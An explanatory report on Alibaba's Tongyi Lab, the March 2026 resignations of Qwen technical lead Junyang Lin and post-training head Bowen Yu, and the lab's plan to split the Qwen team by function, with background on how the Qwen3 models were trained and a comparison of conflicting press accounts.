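# The Tongyi Lab reorganization and the 2026 departures from Alibaba's Qwen team

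## Tongyi Lab, the Qwen team and the people involved

Early on 4 March 2026, Junyang Lin announced on X that he was stepping down as technical lead of Qwen, the AI model family developed by the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Bowen Yu, who ran the later stages of the models' training, left at almost the same time. Both worked in Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's main AI laboratory, which was planning to split the Qwen team into groups by function, leaving Lin with less to manage. The departures drew attention far outside China because Qwen was, by the usual counts, the world's most downloaded family of freely available AI models.

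### The chain of command

Alibaba Group owns Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells access to AI models. In early 2026 the Qwen team was part of Tongyi Lab, which was part of Alibaba Cloud. City News Service's *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026) dates the lab to late 2022, when Alibaba moved the language and vision groups of its research institute, DAMO Academy, into the cloud business. The lab's other teams included Tongyi Wanxiang, which makes image and video generation models, and Tongyi Bailing, which works on speech. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports that the core Qwen team had slightly more than 100 people and the lab's model teams together had a few hundred.

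Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming in Chinese reports) was chief executive of Alibaba Group. In 2025 he was also chief executive of Alibaba Cloud, according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English version of an interview by the Chinese outlet LatePost. Jingren Zhou, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab, ranked below him. An insider told Lu (2026) that Lin reported directly to Zhou (*Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*). Tech Buzz China's *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026) names Lin as the supervisor of Yu, the head of post-training.

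Others worked at Lin's level. Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University, had moved to Tongyi Lab in September 2025 to work on models that handle several kinds of data. Lu's insider said that Hoi, like Lin, reported directly to Jingren Zhou. So did Hao Zhou, a researcher who took over Yu's duties after Alibaba hired him from Google DeepMind in early 2026.

Jingren Zhou had been at Alibaba far longer than any of them. He joined in 2015, ran search and recommendation for the company's shopping sites, and led its work on large AI models from 2020, according to *Jingren Zhou Recognized as ACM Fellow*, a biography on Alibaba's news site Alizila. Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026) reported that in October 2025 he joined the Alibaba Partnership, the small group that steers the whole business, which had shrunk to 17 members by that June.

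Accounts differ on who decided to give the Qwen models away. Many articles about the departure credit Lin, but a year earlier LatePost's interviewer had introduced Jingren Zhou as the main decision-maker. Cheng relays a third account from 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, in which former members of the model team said the early commitment owed much to pressure from Lin and Chang Zhou, an earlier technical head. These accounts can all be true, since Jingren Zhou, as head of the lab, could have approved a policy that his engineers pressed for. But the policy was not Lin's alone, and his exit did not by itself end it.

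### Lin and his colleagues

Lin, born in 1993, joined Alibaba's DAMO Academy in 2019, straight after a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University. One of his early projects was KOBE, a system that wrote personalized product descriptions for Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, according to AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin*. He also contributed to M6, a very large model for text and images that Alibaba released in 2021. When the company formed Tongyi Lab in late 2022, it put him in charge of Qwen. In 2025 it promoted him to P10, one of its highest technical ranks. At 32, he was the youngest person at Alibaba to have reached that rank.

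Cheng writes that Lin took over in 2022 after Chang Zhou departed, but according to Taibo's *Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model, has stepped down* (2026), Chang Zhou did not leave Alibaba until July 2024. Chang Zhou may have moved to other duties first, or Lin may have led Qwen under him for a while. Either way, Lin had been the senior technical figure on Qwen for at least a year and a half when he resigned.

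Yu finished a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2022, joined DAMO Academy that year through a recruitment programme for top graduates, and later led the post-training of Qwen's chat models. Binyuan Hui, who led the Qwen Code programming models, also joined in 2022 and had already left for Meta in January 2026. All three men started their careers at Alibaba and worked on the first Qwen models, according to a LatePost report translated in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026).

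The coverage repeatedly confuses the Qwen models with the consumer chatbot app of the same name, which Alibaba launched in November 2025. On 2 March 2026, two days before Lin's post, the company dropped the older name Tongyi Qianwen and put both the models and the app under the Qwen brand. Lin's team built the models, but Zhang (2026), in *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three*, an early report for the financial news service Yicai, describes him as leaving Alibaba's AI assistant. The app's user numbers are therefore a poor measure of what his team achieved, though they are relevant to what Alibaba wanted from the team.

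### Terms

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts step by step during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and it learns to predict what comes next. A phone keyboard does this on a tiny scale when it suggests the next word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model. It has picked up a great deal of general information but does not reliably answer questions. Given the line "How do I make pancakes?", it may well continue with more questions, as a page from a cooking forum would.

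Post-training turns this base model into something people can use. Developers might train it further on good examples, so that the line about pancakes now produces a recipe. Reinforcement learning is a post-training method that uses rewards and penalties. If the task is to multiply 17 by 24, for example, the model makes many attempts, a program checks each one, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct answer, 408. The method suits mathematics and programming particularly well because a computer can easily check the answers.

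All of this runs on infrastructure, the software and computing systems that spread the work over thousands of chips. When a chip fails, the infrastructure has to restart the job from the last saved copy. How well it works determines how many experiments a team can run in a week.

A modality is a kind of data, such as images or speech. Someone who photographs a foreign menu and asks aloud which dishes contain peanuts is using both.

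The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, for anyone to download and run. Customers of a closed model send each request to the company's servers and usually pay for it. Some open models are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of one model in the Qwen3.5 series, released in February and March 2026, as 4.57 gigabytes, or 1.27 gigabytes compressed. Most reports on Qwen call such models "open source". *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), an independent survey of the field, uses "open-weight" as the more exact term, because it applies whatever the licence and however little the developer discloses about how it made the model.

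### Qwen's standing in early 2026

Anyone with the weights can train them further for their own purposes, producing a derivative model. LatePost reported that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and many Chinese robotics companies built on Qwen this way. People therefore quote the numbers of downloads and derivatives to show Qwen's reach. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) and an Alibaba results statement (2026) give the company's own numbers. Taibo cites the hosting site Hugging Face, and Lambert and Brand did their own count from that site's data.

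| Date of count | Downloads on Hugging Face | Derivative models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 13 January 2026 | 700 million | more than 180,000 | Qwen team, in Xinhua |
| 21 January 2026 | more than 1 billion | – | Alibaba |
| January 2026 | more than 1 billion | more than 200,000 | Taibo |
| 1 March 2026 | 942.1 million | 69% of new ones, February | Lambert and Brand |

The first two rows cannot both describe the same set of models. Lambert and Brand recorded 87.5 million Qwen downloads in all of December and 153.6 million in February, so Qwen could not have gained 300 million within a few weeks of January. The larger totals probably include more kinds of model. Lambert and Brand track only models that produce text, leave out image generators and several other types, and filter suspicious spikes from the older data.

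Qwen's first place is secure despite this. Meta's Llama, which led until September 2025, stood at 476 million in the same count. In February, Qwen had more than twice as many downloads as the next eight developers combined. The release of Qwen3.5 that month tilts the comparison in Qwen's favor, but Qwen was also ahead of eight leading rivals combined in December.

Download counts don't reliably measure how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so automated software tests push the number up, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one. Small models gain most from this. Six small Qwen3 models accounted for 32.9 million downloads in February, about as many as six competing organizations got from all their models. Lu points to a ranking where Qwen did much worse. No Qwen model was in the top five for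 the week of 16 to 22 February on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models.

The derivative totals are even less reliable. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reported that in August 2026 Alibaba put the number above 300,000, while Hugging Face counted 151,448. Hugging Face's August count was lower than the figure the Qwen team had given in January. Lambert and Brand's share of new derivatives is a more reliable measure because they apply one rule to every developer and exclude repackaged copies.

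### Where the information comes from

Four Chinese outlets did most of the original reporting. LatePost broke the story of the resignation and the planned split. 36Kr reconstructed a staff meeting that Alibaba's leaders held on the afternoon of 4 March. Caixin, a business magazine, had a company source on the restructuring, and Yicai found the insider who described the rivalry with Hoi. Nearly all of these sources are unnamed. Some worked in the Qwen team or were close to Lin, which gave them reasons to see the affair his way. Neither Lin nor Alibaba answered City News Service's requests for comment that day.

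Much of the English-language coverage is based on the same few articles. TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026) is two paragraphs long and credits LatePost. City News Service also credits LatePost, Cheng's article is adapted from 36Kr's, and Willison worked from a machine translation of 36Kr and marked his guess about the cause as unconfirmed. Together, these articles provide only one or two independent reports of the planned split. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) is a partial exception because the newsletter's writer, who ranks LatePost among China's most reliable technology media, had his own source, but only for the point that Lin had not yet formally left.

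It is safer to count Zhang's report for Yicai and LatePost's account as one report of the split, not two. Zhang names no source for the split, follows LatePost almost phrase by phrase, and drops the last syllable of Binyuan Hui's name, as the translation of LatePost does.

Translation also adds errors. In Geopolitechs' translation of the 36Kr article, staff had speculated that Hao Zhou would be placed over Lin, but in Cheng's, the rumour was that Zhou would replace Lin. The difference matters to the dispute about whether Lin was pushed out.

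Software writes the summaries attached to articles on Caixin's English site, so they need to be checked against other sources. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), dated 10 March 2026, reports that Lin left on 4 March, but one summary beneath it puts his exit in March 2025 and another in March 2024. The summary under Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) says Alibaba Cloud planned to "spin off" Qwen, whereas LatePost describes the team being divided within the lab. Lin's first degree is also in doubt, because the profile's summary gives it as English, while City News Service and Taibo give it as computer science.

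## How the Qwen team built models as a single unit

Lin's team covered nearly every step of making a model. 36Kr reported, in Geopolitechs' translation, that the team had its own groups for pretraining, post-training and infrastructure. It worked on language, programming and multimodal models. People still specialized, but the team was "integrated" in that all the groups worked under one technical lead, who could settle disagreements between them without going to Jingren Zhou. When Binyuan Hui left, Lin took charge of Qwen Code himself.

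The team worked this way partly because it drew little attention in its early years. A member of Tongyi Lab told LatePost that before the AI boom of 2023, the team had developed in a little-noticed part of Alibaba, where few people interrupted it. Recode China AI describes Qwen as a side project that came to run like a start-up.

### The infrastructure group

Infrastructure was the last part of the work that the Qwen team began to take on itself. Until mid-2025, most of it fell to PAI, Alibaba Cloud's AI platform, which also served other Tongyi Lab teams. LatePost reported that the Qwen team then began to build its own infrastructure group. According to the software-written summary of Caixin's profile, Lin wanted more independence for the team's infrastructure. LatePost dated only the start of the change, so PAI may have kept part of the work until the end.

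A shared platform saves each team from building the same tools, but its engineers have to divide their time among several teams' requests. This tradeoff matters most in reinforcement learning, because the system has to run so many attempts. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Hanzhang Zhou, Xu Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from another Tongyi Lab group, describes training MAI-UI, a model that operates a phone by tapping and typing on the screen. Engineering that raised the number of simulated environments running at once from 32 to 512 improved the model's performance by 5.2 percentage points.

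### From raw text to a finished Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, published in May 2025, is the team's fullest description of its methods and a good record of how much each stage of training relied on the others. It predates the infrastructure group, so Qwen3 presumably ran largely on PAI's systems.

Qwen3 was a family of eight models with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters, or weights. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains 128 small sub-networks, called experts, and activates 8 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It therefore uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

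The team prepared training data with its previous generation of models. It used Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text, to extract the words from large numbers of PDF-like documents, then cleaned them up with Qwen2.5, which yielded trillions of tokens. It also used Qwen2.5 and its specialized versions for mathematics and programming to generate trillions more tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code. The staff who prepared the pretraining data therefore depended on finished models for vision, mathematics and code.

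The collection contained about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, twice as many tokens as for Qwen2.5. The team labelled more than 30 trillion of the tokens by subject, educational value and other qualities, and tested different mixtures on small models before choosing one for the large runs.

| Pretraining stage | Amount of data | Length of each training sequence |
|---|---|---|
| General | more than 30 trillion tokens | 4,096 tokens |
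| Reasoning | about 5 trillion tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Long context | hundreds of billions of tokens | 32,768 tokens |

In the general stage, the model learned languages and facts about the world. In the reasoning stage, it then trained on better data, including more science, programming and synthetic text. In the long-context stage, it learned to handle long documents, and three-quarters of the text came in pieces longer than 16,384 tokens.

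Post-training depends on all of this. The long documents matter because a model that works through a hard problem step by step can write many pages before it reaches an answer. When the team tested Qwen3 on competition mathematics, it allowed up to 38,912 tokens per attempt, more than nine times the sequence length in the first two stages.

Post-training of the largest models also had several stages. The first, which the team called a cold start, was meant to get the base model to write out its reasoning. The team collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, each with a known answer or a test that a computer could run. It used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to help remove questions that were hard to check or that the older model could answer without reasoning. It then generated solutions with QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, and had people check the cases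 where QwQ-32B kept failing. The team kept this training short because too many examples might have tied the model to one way of reasoning and left less for reinforcement learning to improve.

The team then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems whose answers could be checked automatically. It chose problems that were as hard as possible but still within reach of the cold-start model, because there is nothing to reward if a model never finds a correct answer. Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Pretraining sets the starting point for gains like this. In Pandaily's version of the LatePost interview, Jingren Zhou said there was a consensus that all reasoning models depend on powerful base models.

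The model now reasoned at length, which simple questions didn't require. In a stage called thinking mode fusion, the team trained it on a mixture of reasoned and direct answers so that users could choose between them. The team produced the reasoned examples by running the newly trained model on the cold-start questions again and keeping the good answers. This stage merged two product lines that Alibaba had previously offered separately, QwQ for reasoning and Qwen2.5-Instruct for ordinary requests. Jingren Zhou told LatePost that the combined model was far harder to train than a pure reasoning model. The fusion also let users stop the reasoning at a chosen length and get an answer based on the reasoning so far, although the team had never trained the model to do this.

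The last stage, general reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions, using software tools and switching between the two modes on request. The team could reward correct switching only because the fusion stage had already taught the model both modes. Fixed rules scored some answers, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored others by comparing them with a reference answer. Where no reference existed, a separate model trained on people's preferences scored the answer.

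Only Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B went through the full four-stage process. The team trained the other six models from these two by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". The student first trained on answers the teachers had written. Then it wrote its own answers, and training moved its probability for each possible next token closer to the teacher's. The team reported that distillation gave better results than putting a small model through all four stages and took a tenth of the computing time.

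Small models were important to Qwen's popularity. Jingren Zhou recommended the 4-billion-parameter version for phones and the 8-billion one for computers and cars. The team built the small models last, so a delay to the large models would have delayed them too.

The training stages depend on one another no matter who manages the staff, and separate groups can hand over a base model. But an integrated team can more easily send requests back to earlier stages, for instance when the post-training staff want different data in the next pretraining run. Lin wanted to keep these groups close together, which later put him at odds with the plan to separate them.

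### Images, speech and robots

From 2025, Lin also tried to bring together the people who worked on language, images, video and code. A person familiar with the matter told 36Kr that Lin wanted to make training more efficient. At one point the Qwen team proposed a merger with Tongyi Wanxiang (Wan), the lab's image and video team. The proposal failed, but neither Cheng nor Geopolitechs says who turned it down. The Qwen team later developed its own image generator.

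The Qwen team published Qwen-Image, a model that generates images, in August 2025. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL first turns the meaning of the user's request into numbers. A diffusion model with 20 billion parameters uses these numbers to form a compressed picture, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A decoder then expands the picture into pixels. The team chose Qwen2.5-VL partly because it had already learned how words relate to images.

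Qwen-Image was especially good at drawing legible text in images, such as the words on a poster. In the team's own test of single Chinese characters, it drew 58.3 percent correctly, compared with 36.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT Image 1. Sharing a model across the team probably explains only part of this, because the team also trained the generator on progressively longer passages of text and adjusted the decoder using documents full of small print.

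The compression system came from the Wan team, which Qwen had failed to merge with. Qwen-Image uses the encoder of Wan-2.1, a video model whose weights Alibaba had published. The Qwen engineers left that encoder unchanged and retrained only the part that produces still images. They wanted a design that would also work for video, Wan's main field, so that Qwen-Image could become the basis of future video models.

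The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, gives more direct evidence of a gain from combining different kinds of data. The team distilled a stronger model into Qwen3-VL using only text, and the model's reasoning improved markedly both on text and on tasks that involve images. The benefit had gone the other way when the team used a vision model to supply text for Qwen3, a language model.

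The team's speech models reused existing work too. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (September 2025) presented a model that transcribes and translates speech, holds spoken conversations and answers questions about music. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (January 2026) described two models built specifically for transcription. They drew on Qwen3-Omni and on the two smallest Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and added an encoder that converts sound into a form those language models can process. Because the team already had small language models in a range of sizes, it didn't have to train new ones for speech.

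Bloomberg Law's *Alibaba's Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025) reported that on 8 October 2025 Lin announced a "small team for robotics and embodied AI", or AI that acts in the physical world, within Qwen. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen chief reveals new robotics and embodied AI team* (2025) reported his argument that multimodal models were turning into agents, which use tools and memory to carry out long tasks, and should now move into the physical world. LatePost reported that the Qwen team was developing vision-language-action models. Such a model can take a robot's camera view of a table and the instruction "pick up the red cup" and work out how to move the robot's arm.

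Alibaba shared Lin's interest in robotics. A month before his announcement, Alibaba Cloud led a $140 million investment in the Chinese robotics start-up X Square Robot. Tongyi Lab continued the work after he left, and Chen reported in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post* that the lab had launched a set of robot models under the Qwen name.

### Overlaps with other Tongyi Lab teams

By early 2026 the Qwen team resembled what LatePost called a "full-stack AI lab", although it was still one team inside a larger lab. According to LatePost, Qwen did much the same work as the Wan team in image generation, the Bailing team in speech, and Steven Hoi's group in embodied models. Geopolitechs refers to Hoi by his Mandarin name, Xu Zhuhong.

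The overlap in image generation was wider than LatePost's list suggests. In November 2025 yet another Alibaba team published an image generator. *Z-Image* (2025), the paper describing it, names Qwen-Image among the leading open models that were too large for consumer hardware, in effect promoting the new generator over another Alibaba team's model. Hugging Face's *Tongyi-MAI* page lists papers on both Z-Image and MAI-UI, and Hoi is the last-named author of the MAI-UI paper, so Z-Image probably came from his part of the lab.

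These models were not interchangeable. Z-Image has 6 billion parameters and Qwen-Image has 20 billion, and a company may well want a small generator for home computers and a larger one for cloud customers. But the basic research was similar, and the overlap continued after Lin left. A month later, in April, the Wan team published *Wan-Image* (2026), which presents a generator that also combines a language model with a diffusion model.

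The duplication was plainer in speech. According to Zhang in *Alibaba's DingTalk, Tongyi Lab Unveil Next-Gen AI Speech Recognition Model, Report Says*, the lab's voice team and DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging app, launched the speech recognizer Fun-ASR in August 2025. It could handle the technical vocabulary of more than ten industries. That December, the Bailing range also included Fun-Audio-Chat for spoken conversation and Fun-CosyVoice3, which reads text aloud and can reproduce a person's voice in another language. Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud Upgrades Tongyi Bailing Models, Reigniting Competition in Voice AI* (2025) adds that Alibaba released small versions to run on people's own devices. So when Qwen3-ASR appeared in January 2026, Tongyi Lab had two teams that each offered compact speech recognizers and a model for spoken conversation. Fun-ASR's industry vocabulary gave it a business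 niche, but one team could probably have covered both uses.

The evidence is weakest for embodied models. LatePost's unnamed sources said Hoi's group worked in the same field as the Qwen team, but MAI-UI, the group's best-documented project, operates phone screens, not robots. MAI-UI does fit the work on multimodal interaction that Lu describes as Hoi's task at the lab. Both groups were building agents that see and act, so they needed similar skills even where their products differed.

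MAI-UI is another example of cooperation. Hanzhang Zhou and colleagues built it on the Qwen team's Qwen3-VL, added training on phone screens, and offered it in sizes from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Jingren Zhou was a co-author. Hoi's group got a strong vision model this way without joining Lin's team, just as Qwen-Image had benefited from Wan's encoder. But reusing a finished model gives a group no say in how its developers train the next one. For that, it needs regular contact with them, which an integrated team provides.

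The parallel projects competed for the lab's limited staff and computing power, so Jingren Zhou had a practical reason to want fewer of them, whatever he thought of Lin. Both the merger that Lin's team had proposed and the early 2026 plan would have reduced duplication in image generation. The merger would have enlarged the integrated team, while the plan would have divided it and combined the parts with Wan, Bailing and other groups.

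## The plan to divide the team by function

Tongyi Lab planned to replace Lin's integrated team with several specialized groups. LatePost, in Geopolitechs' translation, described this as a move from a vertical structure to a horizontal one, in which each group does one job, such as pretraining, and passes the result to the next.

The Chinese outlets with their own sources agreed that a restructuring was coming. They differed on which groups it would create, whether other teams would absorb the staff, and whether Qwen would stay in the lab.

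### Differing accounts of the plan

LatePost, which published first, listed separate groups for pretraining, post-training, text, multimodal work and other functions, all of which would stay in Tongyi Lab. Later the same day, 36Kr named pretraining, post-training, visual understanding and image generation. It reported that the lab would then merge the parts of the Qwen team with its other teams, such as Wan and Bailing.

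These two accounts are largely compatible. "Multimodal" covers both understanding and generating images, so 36Kr may have had a finer breakdown of the same plan. Wan and Bailing already belonged to Tongyi Lab, so merging with them would not have moved anyone out of the lab.

The merger still makes the plan more drastic. Going by LatePost's list alone, the staff could have stayed in several Qwen groups with separate heads. In 36Kr's version, many of them would have joined colleagues from other teams, which might have left no distinct Qwen team to lead. LatePost may have meant this too, since it also wrote of breaking up and redistributing the model teams.

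Both lists mix stages of training with kinds of data. Every language model goes through pretraining, so that work could have belonged to either a text group or a pretraining group. Perhaps the text group would have set the goals and the pretraining group run the training. Neither outlet explained the arrangement, so it is unclear who would have made the main decisions about a new Qwen model.

The summary of Caixin's 4 March article, which cites a company source for a plan to spin off Qwen, seems to conflict with both accounts. In business English, a spin-off would make Qwen a separate unit or company, which could have kept Lin's team whole.

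The most likely explanation is a translation error, because the Chinese verb *chaifen* can mean either to split something into parts or to spin off a business. The rest of the summary fits a split better. It contrasts Lin's wish to integrate pretraining and post-training with Meta's practice of separating them, which would have little to do with a plan to move the whole team elsewhere. China Daily reported that Eddie Wu's email to staff the next day left the follow-up work with Jingren Zhou and Tongyi Lab, which also fits a split better.

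Other English-language articles add little. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* credits LatePost and mentions only "multiple groups". KrASIA's brief item of 5 March, *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen*, describes Alibaba as consolidating its AI units. This fits 36Kr's version of the plan, in which the lab would have divided one team and merged the parts with others.

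It is also unclear how far the plan had advanced by 4 March. In Geopolitechs' translation, the restructuring was under way and Lin's responsibilities had already shrunk. CnTechPost calls the restructuring "upcoming" in one place and "potential" in another, and Cheng writes that the lab was "reportedly planning" it. Chinese verbs don't change form to show tense, so some of these differences may come from translation.

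The best confirmation that the plan was real came from Alibaba's managers. According to 36Kr, when Qwen staff asked about the restructuring at the 4 March meeting, chief talent officer Jiang Fang admitted that the company had not communicated the change well, although she presented it as an expansion. Her answer confirms that a reorganization was in progress, but not either outlet's list of groups.

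### Function by function

The roles of two people who ran parts of Qwen are less clear than Yu's or Hui's. One is Dayiheng Liu, who spoke for the staff at the meeting and had joined Alibaba in 2021 after a doctorate at Sichuan University. LatePost reported that Liu was in charge of pretraining when Lin left, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. But 36Kr called him the reinforcement learning lead, which would put him in post-training. He may have changed jobs or held both.

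Shuai Bai, a computer vision researcher who also joined in 2021, headed the vision-language models by November 2026, according to *消息称阿里千问Qwen-VL负责人白帅即将离职* (杨, 2026). It is unclear whether he already held that post in March.

| Function | Who ran it before | Where the plan would have put it | How firmly this is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A Qwen group under Lin, probably headed by Liu | A separate pretraining group | LatePost and 36Kr agree on the group; neither names a head |
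| Post-training | Bowen Yu, under Lin | A separate post-training group, probably under Hao Zhou | LatePost and 36Kr agree on the group but not on whether Hao Zhou's role was settled |
| Language models | Qwen staff under Lin | A text group | LatePost only |
| Visual understanding | Qwen staff under Lin | A multimodal group or one of its own | Both outlets report a separation but divide the work differently |
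| Image generation | Qwen staff under Lin; Wan had its own team | A group merged with another team, probably Wan | 36Kr reports the merger; Wan is the obvious partner |
| Speech | Qwen staff under Lin; Bailing had its own team | Probably a merger with Bailing | Inferred from 36Kr's mention of Bailing; neither outlet lists a speech group |
| Programming models | Binyuan Hui until January 2026, then Lin | Not reported | The earlier arrangement is clear, the plan unknown |
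| Infrastructure | Qwen's own group from mid-2025, probably with continued help from PAI | Not reported | Managers spoke on 4 March only of coordination across Alibaba |
| Robotics | Lin's small team; Steven Hoi's group did similar work | Not reported | Unknown |

The last three rows cover work that Lin had recently taken on or built up. LatePost's "other functions" could include any of them. If Lin had kept all three, his job would still have been substantial, but it would not have included the main stages of training.

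Alibaba has not published an organization chart for the plan or said when it was to begin or who drew it up. LatePost and 36Kr attribute the plan to Tongyi Lab, CnTechPost to Alibaba, and the summary of Caixin's article to Alibaba Cloud. As head of the lab, Jingren Zhou very probably approved the plan. He may also have designed it, but the idea could equally have come from his superiors.

### Lin's reduced role

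No outlet reported which groups Lin would have kept. LatePost described only a reduction in what he managed, which CnTechPost called significant. Neither outlet reported any change to his title or rank.

Lin's clearest loss is post-training. Hao Zhou reported to Jingren Zhou, not to Lin, so giving Yu's work to Hao Zhou would have taken post-training away from Lin even without the rest of the plan.

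If the other new groups had followed the same pattern, Lin might have led one or two of them, as Hao Zhou's equal. Suppose a Qwen model kept misreading tables in scanned documents, and the vision staff wanted more such pages in the next pretraining run. Lin could have approved the request himself when both groups worked for him. Under the plan, the head of vision would have had to persuade the head of pretraining or take the matter to Jingren Zhou.

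Some staff feared a bigger change, in which Hao Zhou would take charge of Lin's whole team. Willison thought such an appointment might have triggered Lin's resignation, but he had not confirmed it. 36Kr treated the idea as a rumour, and later events do not support it. Jingren Zhou temporarily took the top position after Lin left, according to the LatePost report that 杨 cites. In September, after several more reorganizations, Liu became head of Qwen's language models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

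### Hao Zhou's arrival

Hao Zhou earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Science and Technology of China and, in 2019, a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He then worked for three years at Meta and about four at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, according to Cheng, who drew on Zhou's LinkedIn profile.

At DeepMind he worked on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The Gemini 1.0 technical report lists him as a co-lead for factual accuracy in Gemini applications, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). His LinkedIn profile credits him with leading multi-step reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.0 and contributing to the Google products AI Mode and Deep Research.

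In multi-step reinforcement learning, a model practises a whole series of actions. To compare two companies' profits, for example, it might search for their accounts, open the documents, run a calculation and write an answer. The Qwen team needed something close to this training as it turned its models into agents, so there was a good technical reason to hire him, whatever the plan meant for Yu or Lin.

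He joined Quark, Alibaba's search and AI assistant app, in January 2026 and moved to Tongyi Lab after a short stay, a Qwen insider told 36Kr. The date of the move is unknown, but he was at the lab by 4 March.

Hao Zhou's stop at Quark makes it harder to tell why Alibaba hired him. KrASIA's sources said the company recruited him to replace Yu as head of Qwen's post-training research. If that was the plan from the start, Alibaba had chosen Yu's successor up to two months before Yu left. But it may have hired him for Quark, or for AI work in general, and picked him for the post-training job later. KrASIA also presents the hire as following Lin's departure, but Hao Zhou had been at Alibaba since January, and only his expected job on Qwen was new in March.

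On the day Lin's resignation became public, outlets disagreed about whether Hao Zhou's new role was settled. LatePost reported that he would take over Yu's role, and Zhang described the handover as done. In Geopolitechs' translation of the 36Kr article, his exact role and reporting lines were still under discussion. Cheng's version also says the formal reporting structure was under discussion, but it describes him as reporting directly to Jingren Zhou. He may already have reported to Jingren Zhou while managers were still deciding what he would run. Many employees expected him to lead post-training, and six days later the summary of Caixin's profile said he had taken over Yu's responsibilities.

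But according to the LatePost report that 杨 cites, Liu ran pretraining after Lin left and was also acting head of post-training and programming models. The accounts can be reconciled if Alibaba had chosen Hao Zhou for post-training but Liu managed the group until Zhou took over. This would also fit 36Kr's report that the role was unsettled, but it would mean that Zhang and the Caixin summary described the handover as complete before it was.

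The first known arrangement after the departures did not follow the plan closely. For a time, one person oversaw both pretraining and post-training, which the lab had intended to separate. This may have been only an emergency measure, since two of the team's leaders had left.

Hao Zhou eventually became Qwen's head of post-training. On 27 November 2026, after an online publisher claimed that he had left, the Qwen team called the story a fabrication and said it would take legal action. According to *千问辟谣：周昊离职不实* (陈, 2026), the team also pointed out that the article had misspelled his name. The publisher had used the wrong one of two Chinese characters pronounced "Hao".

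## The dispute over separating the stages of training

LatePost, in Geopolitechs' translation, reported that for about a year Junyang Lin had repeatedly argued for tighter links between Qwen's pretraining, post-training and infrastructure work. According to the summary of Caixin's profile, Lin favored integrating pretraining and post-training, while the market trend was to separate them.

Neither account quotes him on the subject. His public remarks fit the view the accounts attribute to him, but they are more about methods and computer systems than about how a company should organize its staff.

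### Lin's own words

On 10 January 2026, less than two months before he resigned, Lin spoke at an AI conference in Beijing. According to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he estimated that the United States had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, and said his own team used most of its share to deliver what it had promised. He said a lab this short of chips needs "algorithm-infrastructure co-optimization," whereas a rich lab has little incentive to do it. He meant that researchers should adapt their training methods to the computing systems, and engineers should adapt the systems to the methods. He also wondered whether a model and the chip it runs on could be designed together.

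He also described how the team's small models began. The Qwen team had made a 1.8-billion-parameter model only to test pretraining ideas without using much compute. A junior colleague persuaded him to release it so that students with limited computing power could finish their research. Phone makers then asked for a model with between 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the team made one. Because the team was so small, outside requests could quickly reach the people who did the pretraining.

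In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay he published after leaving Alibaba, Lin argues that once a model learns to reason at length, reinforcement learning becomes "a systems problem". The developer has to generate huge numbers of attempts, check them quickly and keep the updates to the model stable. Agents make this harder because, while a programming agent waits for its code to run, the chips that generate attempts sit idle, and those that update the model run out of finished attempts to train it on.

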